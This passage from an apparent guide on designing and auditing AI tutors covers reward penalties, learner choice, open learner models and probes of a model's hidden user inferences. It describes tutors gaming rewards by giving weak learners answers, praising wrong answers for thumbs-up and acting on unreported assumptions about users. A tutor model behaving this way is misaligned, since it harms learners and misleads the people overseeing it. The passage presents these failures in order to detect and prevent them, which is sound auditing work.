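The tutor trained only on solving looks the most effective because the student could still see the conversation when it answered, so copying a solution counted as much as understanding one. The drop from 36.2 to 25.3 points doesn't necessarily mean that the more restrained tutor taught less. The tutor leaked more solutions with λ = 1 (18.4%) than with λ = 0.75, which breaks the overall pattern, so small differences between rows may be noise.

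A penalty can also leave the tutor with an incentive to give the weakest learners the solution. If giving away the solution guarantees a right answer, it earns a reward of 1 − λ, while an acceptable hint earns, on average, the student's chance of succeeding with that hint. With λ = 0.5, giving the solution away earns more reward for any student whose chance is below 50%. With λ = 0.75, the threshold is 25%. A tutor that estimates each learner's ability could therefore learn to teach stronger students but give weaker ones the answers. Setting λ to 1 or more removes this incentive, and so does Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' stricter version, which gives no credit for solving when a judge rejects the conversation. They trained with only one student model, so their results can't show whether real weak learners would be given answers more often.

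They also note that a proper test of learning would come later and use different problems. Adak and colleagues describe the difficulty this creates for training. Scores for each reply are easy to train on but also easy to game. Delayed results reflect learning better, but they are noisy and often depend on how realistic a simulated student is. If the simulated student is easy to exploit, the builder may reward the wrong behaviour without noticing.

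### What students can do without the tutor

The Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues avoided much of this problem. Its algorithm chose exercises by predicted performance and wasn't rewarded for students' approval or time in the app. It controlled only the exercises' difficulty, so it couldn't flatter students or give them answers. The chatbot could have done both, but it was instructed to withhold answers, and the algorithm didn't train it. Keeping the optimised part of a tutor from controlling the wording of the conversation is a useful precaution for other builders.

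The final exam, taken without devices, measured what students could do alone, so the adaptive group's advantage of 0.15 standard deviations is much better evidence of learning than a higher solve rate during practice would have been. The researchers attribute the advantage to extra effort, but this is less certain because they didn't randomise effort, and more motivated students may both practise longer and learn more. They also didn't compare the algorithm with one that rewarded time or approval, or test the students again months later.

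Better practice results can even be followed by worse exam results. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites a Wharton study in which students with generative AI did better while practising but, after losing access to it, scored 17% worse in exams than students who had never had it.

Two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland illustrate a similar weakness in usage figures. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 6,000 middle school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, an AI maths tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Half the students reached that level of use, which is high for educational software. But keen students may have used Goblins more and might have done better anyway, so the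 study can't separate the tutor's effect from that of keenness.

Liu's other study randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades, and because the classes were chosen at random, students' motivation can't so easily explain the difference. The size of the effect is probably uncertain with only 30 professors, and a college assistant differs from a middle school maths tutor, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But only the second could have detected harm from a tutor that people use.

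### How to run the check

The builder should start by listing every figure that influences how the tutor behaves. This includes the rewards used in training, the results that decide which version to release, and any targets for the staff who write its instructions and notifications. The weights belong on the list too, since OpenAI's trouble came from adding new rewards that diluted an old one. For each figure, the builder should ask how a tutor could raise it without teaching anybody anything:

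| Measure | A cheap way to raise it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Agree with wrong answers and praise everything | Later test results of the learners who gave them |
| Time in the app | Drag out explanations or make leaving feel bad | Time needed to learn each skill |
| Problems solved | Give answers away or set easier problems | New problems solved without help |
| Skills mastered | Lower the mastery threshold | The independent test from the accuracy audit |
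| Pass rate | Nudge weak learners to leave | Results of everyone who started |

An auditor should then repeat the paired audit, varying the learner's susceptibility instead of her background. Both versions use the learner who turned 2x + 4 = 6 into x + 4 = 3, with the same skills and messages. In one version, the tutor's records show that she accepts whatever it tells her and gives a thumbs-up when it praises her. In the other, they show that she questions explanations and gives a thumbs-up when it finds a mistake. The auditor counts how often the tutor points out the error, praises the wrong line, gives away the solution or presses her to continue, and compares the differences between the two versions with those between identical runs. Gentler wording for a nervous learner is fine, as long as she finds out that the line is wrong.

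Reading random transcripts is a poor substitute for comparing pairs of learners. If 2% of learners are susceptible, 500 conversations will include about ten of them. If the tutor praises wrong answers from half of those ten, that will show up in about five conversations, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as stray errors. In 100 pairs, each with one susceptible learner and one who isn't, the same tutor would do it about 50 times with the susceptible learners and hardly ever with the others.

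The pairs should resemble the tutor's real lessons and records, because Williams and colleagues' models behaved normally on general tests. An auditor may still not think of the cue that matters, so they should also look for learners who rate the tutor highly but do badly in later tests, and read their conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers public policy, finance and health, measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well they work. An auditor should do the same, because a tutor that tries to make learners feel guilty has a fault even if most of them ignore the attempt.

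Finally, the builder should compare versions of the tutor by what learners can do without it. Learners should be assigned to versions at random, as in an override experiment. A few weeks after the teaching ends, the builder should test all of them, including any who quit, on new problems and without AI. The builder needs about 700 learners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one in Taipei. A company can measure thumbs-up ratings in an afternoon, so it will be tempted to rely on those instead. A reasonable compromise is to use quick measures to reject a new version, but require the delayed test before calling it an improvement. The builder should keep the test questions out of the tutor's training, because otherwise the tutor could learn to raise test scores without teaching much.

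## Deciding which choices the learner keeps

A builder who judges a tutor by what learners can later do alone will sometimes want the tutor to refuse a request, because a student who asks for the answer may learn more by working it out. But if the tutor makes every decision, the learner has no say in her own education and can't correct the tutor when it misjudges her.

It helps to separate four choices:

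- the goal, such as passing an exam or learning enough algebra to write a game;
- the next topic;
- the difficulty of the problems;
- when to get help, and how much of the solution it gives away.

Researchers call it learner control when the learner decides, system control when the software decides, and shared control when they divide the decision, as when the tutor picks three suitable problems and the learner chooses one. A single tutor can mix these, for example by letting learners choose their topics but giving them no control over hints.

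### Why choice might matter

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people are more motivated by activities that meet their needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. Autonomy here means acting willingly, not acting alone. A girl who practises fractions because she needs them for her game can be autonomous even if the tutor picks every problem. A choice between two worksheets she thinks are pointless gives her very little autonomy. The theory therefore supports letting learners set goals and explaining the tutor's decisions to them more than it supports adding menus of tasks.

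But a free choice of problems can frustrate a learner's need for competence, since the learner may fail at most of them. Patzak and Zhang (2025), in *Blending Teacher Autonomy Support and Provision of Structure in the Classroom*, reviewed 94 studies and found that researchers disagree on whether supporting autonomy and providing structure help each other or conflict.

Learners should also keep some choices because the education belongs to them, whether or not choosing improves their motivation or results. Suppose a tutor could show that a woman would learn Spanish 10% faster by starting with grammar, but she wants to start with conversation so that she can talk to her father-in-law. The tutor should tell her that starting with grammar would be 10% faster and then do as she asks. Even if it is better than she is at picking exercises that teach a skill, that doesn't make it a better judge of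 what she wants the skill for. This argument is strongest for goals and weakest for details such as which of two similar exercises comes first.

### Why learners often choose badly

When Ana reads a worked solution to an equation with fractions, every line may look obvious, and she may conclude that she could have written it herself. Kooi, Knoop-van Campen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners*, review research in which learners, like the students in active classes, took hard work as a sign that they had learned less. They therefore tend to avoid effective methods that take effort. But learners who had set their own goals and chosen to make the effort no longer made this mistake, which is a reason to let them choose goals.

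In *Shared Control Over Task Selection*, Corbalan, van Merriënboer and Kicken describe a paradox in which learners need practice at directing their own learning but can't do it well until they have the skills the practice is meant to teach.

The most worrying evidence concerns letting learners choose when to get help. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave more than 200 chess-club students 12 weeks of training on an app. It alerted all of them when a position contained an especially good move, and gave them feedback after they had moved. Some students, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others, and completed 24% fewer training games. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and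 11 times in the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. Stronger players were no better at resisting it. Having the button also reduced how much the most motivated students improved, but by less.

The article concludes that the system should decide when to help. But students controlled the button and not the alerts, and only the button gave away the solution. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, students without the button never saw the best move before playing. The experiment therefore can't show whether a button that gave small hints would have done any harm.

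Other studies suggest that the effect of AI help depends greatly on what it gives away. In the Wharton study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), students who had plain GPT-4 used it as a "crutch" and did worse in exams after losing access to it. A version with safeguards largely avoided this harm. Unrestricted help may also do damage quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes did worse once they lost it, and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

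Forcing help on learners can also harm them. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes two five-week experiments with 387 physics students. When the system was compulsory, AI hints raised low achievers' results by 0.67 standard deviations, but high achievers became worse at regulating their own learning (−0.48) and had no gains to offset this. When students could choose when to get help, high achievers' results rose by 0.38. The compulsory experiment had only 121 students, divided by achievement and type of help, so these figures are rough. They suggest that a tutor should offer hints to a struggling learner who doesn't ask, but wait for a strong learner to ask.

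A tutor can also teach learners to ask for help well. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a system that guides students' requests to an AI while they solve problems. The system helped them remember more, though their ratings of their own self-regulation changed no more than a comparison group's.

### Who should pick the problems

Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer (2008), in *Selecting Learning Tasks*, tested adaptation and choice separately. They taught 55 Dutch vocational students about diet and body weight. For some students, the program set the difficulty and support according to their results and the effort they reported. The others got a sequence the program had chosen for someone else. Within each group, some students could pick one of three tasks and the rest took the one they were given.

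Students with adapted tasks scored 13.6 out of 17 on a later test, compared with 12.0 for the others. Choice had no significant effect on scores. It slightly raised the effort students said they put into understanding the material, from 4.1 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, but didn't make the lessons more interesting to them. The choice was very small, since the three tasks differed only in details such as the age and habits of the person described. With only 50 students taking the test, the experiment would probably have missed any effect much below 0.8 standard deviations.

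Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven gave learners a more meaningful choice in Lynnette, the equation tutor from the earlier example. In their experiment, some of the 294 middle school students chose which level to practise and for how long, while Lynnette picked the problems within that level. These students also got a lesson on moving on once they had mastered a level, stars for choosing unmastered levels, and regular reviews of their choices. For the rest, Lynnette made all the decisions using BKT. Among the 200 students in the main analysis, those who chose gained 0.30 standard deviations more than the others.

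Better problem choices probably don't explain the students' larger gains. Only 1.4% of the problems they chose were ones they had already mastered, so they practised nearly what BKT would have assigned. The lesson and reviews may have helped by making them think about their progress. The result is also uncertain, because most students could already solve the equations at the start and neither group improved significantly overall. When Long and Aleven removed the extra support in a later unit, students who chose their own levels did no better than those who didn't.

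Meta-analyses find that giving learners choices has small average effects. Karich, Burns and Maki pooled 18 studies in *Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology* (2014) and found that learner control raised results by 0.05 standard deviations, practically nothing. In research on physical skills, where choice had seemed to help, McKay (2022) estimated an effect of only 0.11 in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results.

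Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues, in *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability* (2025), reviewed 217 studies of simulations in higher education, mostly in medicine. They conclude that the system should decide how much support students get, and that students should decide the order of tasks. Their figures give only weak support for this:

| Who decides | Average effect of the simulation | Studies |
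|---|---|---|
| Support: the same for everyone | 0.92 | 100 |
| Support: the system | 0.98 | 25 |
| Support: the learner | 0.75 | 12 |
| Order of tasks: the same for everyone | 0.87 | 109 |
| Order of tasks: the learner | 1.10 | 34 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The review found no studies in which the system adapted the order, so it can't show that learners choose the order better than software does. One result challenges the usual assumption that beginners shouldn't choose the order themselves. When all learners got the same support, simulations had an effect of 1.37 on beginners who chose the order of tasks and 0.68 on those who didn't. But the first figure comes from only nine studies, which may have differed from the others in many ways.

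If letting learners choose problems makes little difference to average results, a builder needs a reason other than test scores to deny them the choice. But the average may hide some learners who choose very badly. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (Aleven, 2026) used data from 261 students to simulate different ways of choosing problems. Limits on the choice made poor strategies much more efficient and hardly affected good ones. The simulation leaves out any resentment learners might feel at being limited, but its results are a reason to prefer a few targeted limits, such as a cap on repeating mastered problems, over full system control.

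### What students want from a tutor that watches them

*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 students in grades 7 to 11 at three public schools in China. When stuck on a maths problem, 65.6% wanted hints so they could keep thinking, 17.5% wanted more time, and only 3.0% wanted the answer. If a tutor could detect that they were stuck, 52.4% wanted small hints first and stronger help later, 24.2% wanted help only on request, and 20.3% were happy for the tutor to step in with reminders or help.

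Most of the learners did not want the tutor to watch them too closely. About three quarters would let it use their problem-solving steps (74.5%) and common mistakes (73.0%). Fewer would let it use how long they had been stuck (55.2%), and only 34.8% would let it monitor whether they were paying attention. Just 23.0% wanted help when they were distracted, and many said they already had their own ways to deal with it, such as taking a break. A tutor can do most of its job with steps and mistakes, so attention tracking should be off unless the learner turns it on.

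The students were describing a tutor they hadn't used, and their teachers had passed on the invitations, so some may have said what they thought they should. The chess players' behaviour also suggests that people press a solution button more than they would like to. But someone can sincerely want hints when planning her week and want the answer at ten o'clock at night. A tutor could let her set a rule in advance, such as "show me the solution only after two attempts", and change it only between sessions, so that she still makes the decision, but at a better moment. A builder would need to test whether learners keep such rules or switch them off.

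### Seven, sixteen and adult

No experiment settles how to divide the choices by age. The following division is a starting point, based on how well learners can judge each choice and how hard a mistake is to undo:

| Choice | Seven-year-old | Sixteen-year-old | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | School and parents decide, and the child picks projects | The learner decides within required courses | The learner decides |
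| Next topic | The child picks from two or three suggestions | The learner picks, and the tutor points out missing groundwork | The learner picks, with the same advice |
| Difficulty | The child can ask for easier or harder problems for a short time | The learner decides, with regular checks | The learner decides |
| Help | Hints at any time, solutions after an attempt | Hints at any time, and the learner sets the rule for solutions unless a teacher has | The learner decides, and can ask for the answer at once |

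Adults who are new to a subject may choose problems to work on as badly as teenagers do. The main difference is that adults have more right to make that mistake. If an adult ignores good advice about her own evening class, the tutor should respect her decision.

Children need the most protection when making choices that close off others. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should protect options that children can't yet use. A sixteen-year-old should be able to try harder maths without permission, but dropping the subject should require a conversation with a teacher and usually a parent, not just a change of setting.

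Teachers have information the tutor lacks, such as a pupil's recent illness or an exam on Friday, so they should be able to change the topic or difficulty. Parents of a young child can reasonably decide when she uses the tutor and what data it collects, but they shouldn't be able to switch off her hints or lock her on the hardest level. By the time she is sixteen, a summary of her progress is usually enough for her parents, and she would find it harder to admit that she is confused if they read every message.

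### A learner asks for harder problems

Suppose Ana, who is in the easier algebra course, asks for equations with fractions. The tutor estimates a 30% chance that she could manage them after a short lesson, so it recommends more whole-number equations.

Refusing spares her some failure, but it also prevents the practice and the evidence that could change the tutor's estimate. Her request is some evidence that the estimate is wrong, since she may have learned fractions from her brother. A refusal would make sense if the exam were next week and she still had gaps in the basics, but even then the tutor could set a date for her to try.

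If the tutor simply agrees when a learner asks for a harder level, she may get most of the problems wrong without knowing that the tutor expected this, and decide that she is bad at maths. She may also stay at the harder level out of pride.

The research on harder problems is mixed. Kooi and colleagues let 98 Dutch fifth-graders switch between problems that they had roughly an 85%, 75% or 65% chance of solving. The 13 who mostly switched to hard problems were better at maths than the 30 who mostly switched to easy ones. The children who chose hard problems finished fewer of them, but the two groups' gains didn't differ significantly. The children seem to have chosen sensibly, but the study had no group for whom the software alone set the difficulty, so it can't show whether they chose better than the software would have. Two earlier studies that Kooi and colleagues describe also had conflicting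 results. In one, secondary students who chose harder geography questions learned faster. In the other, software gave primary pupils harder maths problems, and they finished fewer and learned less.

The better response is to agree, with a warning and a way back. The tutor teaches a short lesson on fractions and then sets five problems. Suppose that learners who can manage fractions after the lesson get 80% of such problems right, and those who can't get 20%. The first kind will get at least three out of five right 94% of the time, and the second kind only 6% of the time. If Ana gets three or more right, the chance that she can manage fractions becomes

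$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.942}{0.30 \times 0.942 + 0.70 \times 0.058} \approx 0.87$$

If she gets two or fewer right, it falls to about 3%. Five problems can therefore settle most of the disagreement in perhaps half an hour.

The warning should appear only once, describe the problems and give an honest forecast: "These are a big step up, and most people with your recent answers get fewer than half right at first. You can ask for hints or go back whenever you like." Telling her that she isn't ready would add nothing useful and might put her off. If she goes back, she should return to exactly where she left off, and mistakes with fractions shouldn't lower the tutor's estimate of her other skills. If she does badly but wants to continue, the tutor can add support and suggest another try in two weeks. An adult can ignore that suggestion, but if a child keeps failing, the tutor should tell a teacher.

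The tutor should also grant requests for easier problems, but set a date for returning to the usual level. In Kooi and colleagues' study, the children who mostly chose easy problems got fewer right than the software had predicted. They may have tried less hard, or lacked an earlier skill that even the easy problems required. The tutor should check for a missing skill before making the work even easier.

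Builders should keep the results of these trials separate from those of an override experiment, because learners who ask for harder work are probably more confident than those who don't. But if most of the learners who ask pass the trial, the tutor is underestimating them and should offer the same trial to learners who haven't asked.

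## Showing learners what the tutor has inferred

A learner can ask for harder problems only if she realises that hers are easy. If a tutor leaves fractions out of Ana's course without telling her, she may assume that everybody gets the same lessons. An open learner model would show her the tutor's low estimate and the answers it is based on.

John Self proposed opening learner models to students in 1988. He thought builders of tutoring software were working too hard to guess things students could tell them. He also thought that seeing the model would make students think about their own knowledge and would end the pretence that the software understood them perfectly. In 1995, Susan Bull and Helen Pain built Mr Collins, a language tutor that displayed its estimate of a student's understanding beside the student's own confidence. Judy Kay's 1997 system laid the model out as a tree of topics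 and let learners add information to it.

*Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* (Bull, 2016) lists what designers hoped to achieve by showing learners their models. Learners could see the data that software held about them and correct it when it was wrong or out of date. Seeing the model might also help them reflect on their learning, plan what to study and trust the tutor's decisions.

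The most common display is the skill meter, a bar that fills as the estimate for a skill rises. Trees and concept maps also show how skills fit together. Word clouds make the strongest and weakest skills stand out, but they are poor at showing the borderline skills that a placement may depend on. Next-TELL, a system that Bull describes, has eight kinds of display and lists each piece of evidence with its source and weight. Another system highlighted passages that it had added to or left out of a text, with notes such as "This was included because your level was: basic". A note like that would help Ana most, because she can't tell from a bar stuck at 30% that her course has no fractions in it.

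### Whether seeing the model helps

Long and Aleven (2013), in *Supporting Students' Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model*, tested a display of the tutor's skill estimates in a tutor for linear equations. They randomly assigned 62 seventh-graders to versions with and without the display. After each problem, students with the display rated how well they could solve that type of equation and named their weakest skill. The skill bars appeared and moved only after they had done this, so that students could compare their own judgement with the tutor's. After five lessons, the 56 students who had finished the course took a test of 7 equations and 12 true-or-false questions about concepts. Students who had used the display scored significantly higher overall (p = 0.031).

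The benefit was probably smaller than this suggests. When the group results are averaged, students with the display finished about 1.9 marks ahead out of 19, but they had started about 1.3 marks ahead. That initial gap wasn't statistically significant, but the test that gave p = 0.031 seems to have compared only the final scores. Both groups improved by about 20 percentage points on the equations. The display also didn't help students judge their own ability more accurately.

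*Enhancing learning outcomes through self-regulated learning support with an Open Learner Model* (Long and Aleven, 2017) reports a second, larger experiment, which brought the total to 302 students. The overall benefit did not reappear. Students with the open model learned more only when they also had some say in which problems to do. This makes sense, because knowing your weak skills is more useful if you can choose to practise them.

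Seeing a low estimate might discourage the learners who most need help. Tanimoto (2005), in *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models*, warns that the details of a model can confuse or upset students, but he doesn't measure how often this happens. One experiment with SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, is mildly reassuring. Seeing the model made no significant difference to students overall, but the weaker students who saw it scored higher than the weaker students who didn't.

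Comparisons with other learners are riskier. Somyürek and Brusilovsky (2015), in *Impact of Open Social Student Modeling on Self-Assessment of Performance*, followed graduate students through an 11-week database course. A private model improved their regular self-assessment, and so did a version that added a social comparison. But graduate students are used to doing well, so their results are weak evidence about a ten-year-old who is behind. In the English mixed classes, watching classmates succeed may have hurt low attainers' confidence. In a review of research on open learner models, Bodily, Kay and colleagues found that 52% of papers described systems that gave students some standard to compare themselves with. A tutor can compare learners with their own earlier work or the course requirements, and show comparisons with other learners only when an older learner asks.

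### Why language models are harder to open

A tutor that uses BKT stores its estimate as a number, which it can display directly. In a tutor that runs on a language model, the judgement that shaped a lesson may exist only as a pattern in the activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes while producing a reply. The model can also write a clear, friendly description of the learner when asked, but that description may not match the judgement that shaped the lesson.

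In 2026, the conference on Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED) held a workshop on this problem in Seoul, *Open Learner Models in the Age of Generative AI*. The organisers describe it as a tempting shortcut to give a learner's history to a language model and let it answer questions such as "what do I struggle with?", but warn that its answers can be "fluent yet wrong". They asked what an explanation must do to count as a genuinely open model, what safeguards it needs, and how to judge whether it is accurate, fair and trusted by learners. They also asked what it means for learners to contest a representation they can't inspect.

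Suppose Ana asks why she keeps getting whole-number equations, and the tutor replies that she made several mistakes in September. She may have made those mistakes, but the tutor may be choosing the equations because of a note in her school record that English isn't her first language. A reasonable standard is that learners can check the evidence for the tutor's claims about them, and that changing a claim changes the teaching as the explanation implies. The three main ways of showing learners what a language-model tutor has inferred differ in how well they meet this standard.

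### Asking the tutor

Asking a tutor what it has inferred about a learner needs no extra software, but the answer may be a new guess that played no part in the earlier teaching. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, compared asking a model about its users with reading its activations. In real conversations, a small Llama model guessed the user's gender correctly 56% of the time when asked. A decoder, a second model trained to interpret the activations, was right 61% of the time. When the Llama model wrote an imaginary biography or obituary of the user, the decoder agreed with the gender it gave them 73% of the time. A model can therefore act on an assumption that it doesn't reliably report.

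An AI tutor's reports about its own internal states are not always made up. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers planted known concepts in models' activations, and the models could sometimes notice and name them. But the researchers needed the planted concepts to tell real reports from made-up ones, and a learner can't tell them apart from the conversation alone.

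Learners may not know which inferences to ask about. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that some models can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher. Models can make such inferences from, for example, an email address that the surrounding software puts in the prompt. A school account could give a tutor the same kind of clue, and few pupils would think to ask whether their address had affected their lesson.

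### Showing saved memory or a structured record

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that users of current chatbots can read and delete stored memories, but they distinguish these memories from inferences. A memory is a fact taken from what the user wrote, such as "has an algebra exam in January", while an inference is a conclusion that goes further, such as "gets anxious about exams". A complete list of memories can therefore omit the conclusions that matter most.

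When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, it said that lessons would draw on questions about the learner's level and on memory of earlier chats. It said it was still exploring progress tracking across conversations. Khan Academy already shows learners their level in each skill, though a level doesn't explain why Khanmigo gave a particular hint. Because these products change often, a buyer should try the current version, for example by making the same mistake in several lessons and looking for a screen that shows what the tutor concluded and what it changed as a result.

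Monteiro and colleagues built software that made inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories, to find out how people react to such inferences. It showed each one with a confidence level and links to the messages behind it. The participants rated 215 inferences, judging 77% accurate and about 16% inaccurate. They were mostly curious and comfortable, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of these inferences were wrong, including a lasting habit inferred from a single request. Others were right but were about something the person didn't want to see there.

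The researchers' software made the inferences, participants chose half of the ones they rated, and the software picked the other half for being sensitive, so the 77% isn't an error rate for ChatGPT. The reactions are still useful to anyone building a tutor. Participants were least comfortable when an inference was both intrusive and surprising, and 15 of the 18 wondered how the system could have known. Links to the evidence at least show where an inference came from.

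A developer can go further and have the tutor record its conclusions in a structured form before it teaches. In *Evidence-Decision-Feedback*, Cohn, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with Copa, a GPT-5 assistant that helps students build computer models of moving objects. Some parts of Copa turn students' actions into a shared learner record. Another part uses the record and the conversation to choose a teaching move, such as testing the students' understanding, and writes the reply. Each decision comes with a stated reason, so a reader can trace it to what the students did.

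Cohn and colleagues tried Copa with 33 pairs of high school students. As a pair's score on a task rose, Copa probed their understanding less often (a correlation of −0.34) and more often pushed them to go further (0.42). These correlations fit with the record guiding the teaching, but they don't prove it did, because the conversation also changed as students improved. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones, because a language model wrote them.

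A builder can test whether an entry affects the teaching by changing it, say from "not yet secure" to "secure", and running the same lesson 20 times with each version. If the teaching differs no more between versions than between identical runs, the entry has no detectable effect. The paired audit for background covers the opposite fault, where the teaching changes even though the record stays the same. Another reason to keep a conventional learner model behind the record, according to Hooshyar and colleagues, is that educators can inspect which data affected an estimate. The language model can then put the entry into plain words without inventing it.

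### Reading the internal state

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried to display a chatbot's hidden assumptions directly. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a model whose activations anyone can examine. Language models wrote thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. The researchers ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the model's activations. They then trained linear probes to identify the user's group from those activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. On new conversations of the same kind, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the characteristic.

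The researchers also shifted the chatbot's activations towards one group or another to see whether its answers changed. In one test, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

Their dashboard, TalkTuner, showed the four guesses beside the chat, each with a percentage, and users could change them. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but this gap is uncertain because there were only eight men and eleven women. The researchers did not ask about participants' socioeconomic status, so they could not check that guess.

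Participants strongly wanted to see the guesses, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average, and rated the controls almost as highly. Five were also uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred. Nearly half discovered biased answers by changing the settings. One man had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and when he set his status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Another participant got much shorter answers after changing the education level or status. A tutor with that fault would explain less to learners it took to be less educated.

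Later work casts doubt on the highest accuracy figures. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained similar probes on conversations in which users introduced themselves with or without stating their background. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, built probes in that style from artificial cues and tested them on natural conversations, where the probes had to match the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. The probes' scores fell from about 0.98 to about 0.4, where 1 is perfect. Holmov and colleagues' own method, which learns from natural conversations, scored 0.66 to 0.68. The 13 characteristics they tested include gender, income and trust in AI, but no school skill such as adding fractions.

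*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a language model's activations into ordinary sentences. One model describes the activations in words, another tries to rebuild them from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. But the descriptions contain some false details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

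These methods suit an auditor better than a learner. They can reveal an assumption nobody thought to look for, which a paired audit can then test, but many tutors run on commercial models whose activations the builder can't see. Showing the results to children could hurt them. A girl from a poor family gains nothing from a panel that reads "lower status, 82%", and the builder should instead make sure that this guess doesn't affect her lessons.

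### What to show for each inference

A structured record is the best basis for what a tutor shows the learner. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) lists things that an open learner model can reveal, including its uncertainty, its sources and how it affects the teaching. Each entry in the tutor's record should have five parts.

The claim should describe the learner's current ability in a specific skill, such as adding fractions with different denominators, rather than a general trait such as being weak at maths. The evidence should include the learner's actual answers, with dates, including any that contradict the claim. The confidence should come from an accuracy audit, because a percentage that a language model simply generates may mean nothing. The entry should also state what the tutor will change, including anything it will leave out, and give an expiry date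 with an explanation of what happens when it passes.

Here is one entry for a ten-year-old and one for the woman who is learning Spanish to talk to her father-in-law, with invented figures:

| Part | Ten-year-old | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | You're still learning to add fractions with different bottom numbers. | You often use *ser* where Spanish needs *estar* to describe how somebody feels. |
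| Evidence | You got 1 of the last 5 right. On Tuesday you wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. When the bottom numbers matched, you got 4 out of 4. | This happened in 6 of your last 9 sentences about feelings, from 20 November to 3 December. "Mi suegro es aburrido" means that your father-in-law is boring, not bored. |
| Confidence | Fairly sure, but five questions isn't many. | About 80%. In our tests, 8 in 10 learners with similar answers still made this mistake. |
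| What changes | Your next two lessons will start with fraction pictures. You'll still do all the usual problems. | Each conversation will start with a two-minute exercise on feelings. You can turn it off. Your topics stay the same. |
| Expiry | Friday. You'll get four new questions, and the pictures will stop unless you still need them. | 31 December, or sooner if you get four out of five right in conversation. |

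The child's entry avoids percentages and includes something she can already do. Both entries need a button that opens the full list of answers and another for disagreeing with the entry. If Ana had an entry like these, its most important line would be "Your course leaves out equations with fractions until the end of term."

The display should also state who else can see the entries. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their comfort with the chatbot company using an inference at 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. A pupil may likewise be happy for the tutor to know she is struggling but not want her classmates to know.

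Tanimoto points out that a builder might drop useful estimates from a model because they are hard to explain. It is better to keep them and explain them in plain language. But if nobody can explain an estimate honestly to the learner or her parents, the tutor shouldn't use it to decide her level.

A builder can test the wording by asking a few learners what they think an entry means and what will happen next. To find out whether the display discourages anyone, the builder should show it to a random half of learners at first. For learners with the lowest estimates, the builder should separately compare how many quit and how well they do on an independent test, with and without the display.

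## Handling a learner's challenge to an inference

When a learner disputes an entry in their record, the tutor has to find out whether the entry is right. Suppose the tutor has recorded that Ana can't yet add fractions with different denominators, but she says she can. Her brother may have taught her, or a worked example may have made her overconfident. A good procedure settles the matter quickly, without simply taking her word for it or wearing her down.

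### Editing, persuading and negotiating

Researchers have tried three ways to let learners revise a learner model. With an editable model, Ana would change the entry herself and the tutor would accept her version. With a persuadable model, she would ask for a change and get it only if she passed a short test. With a negotiated model, the system would store her opinion beside the tutor's estimate, and she and the tutor could question each other, offer evidence or suggest a compromise.

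Mr Collins, a language tutoring program from 1995, let students negotiate its ratings of their knowledge. In *Open Learner Models*, Bull describes a dispute over where to put Portuguese pronouns. A student thinks the program should be "very sure" of her knowledge, and it shows her that only two of her last five attempts were right. She can then accept the program's rating, accept a compromise, ask for a justification or give her own.

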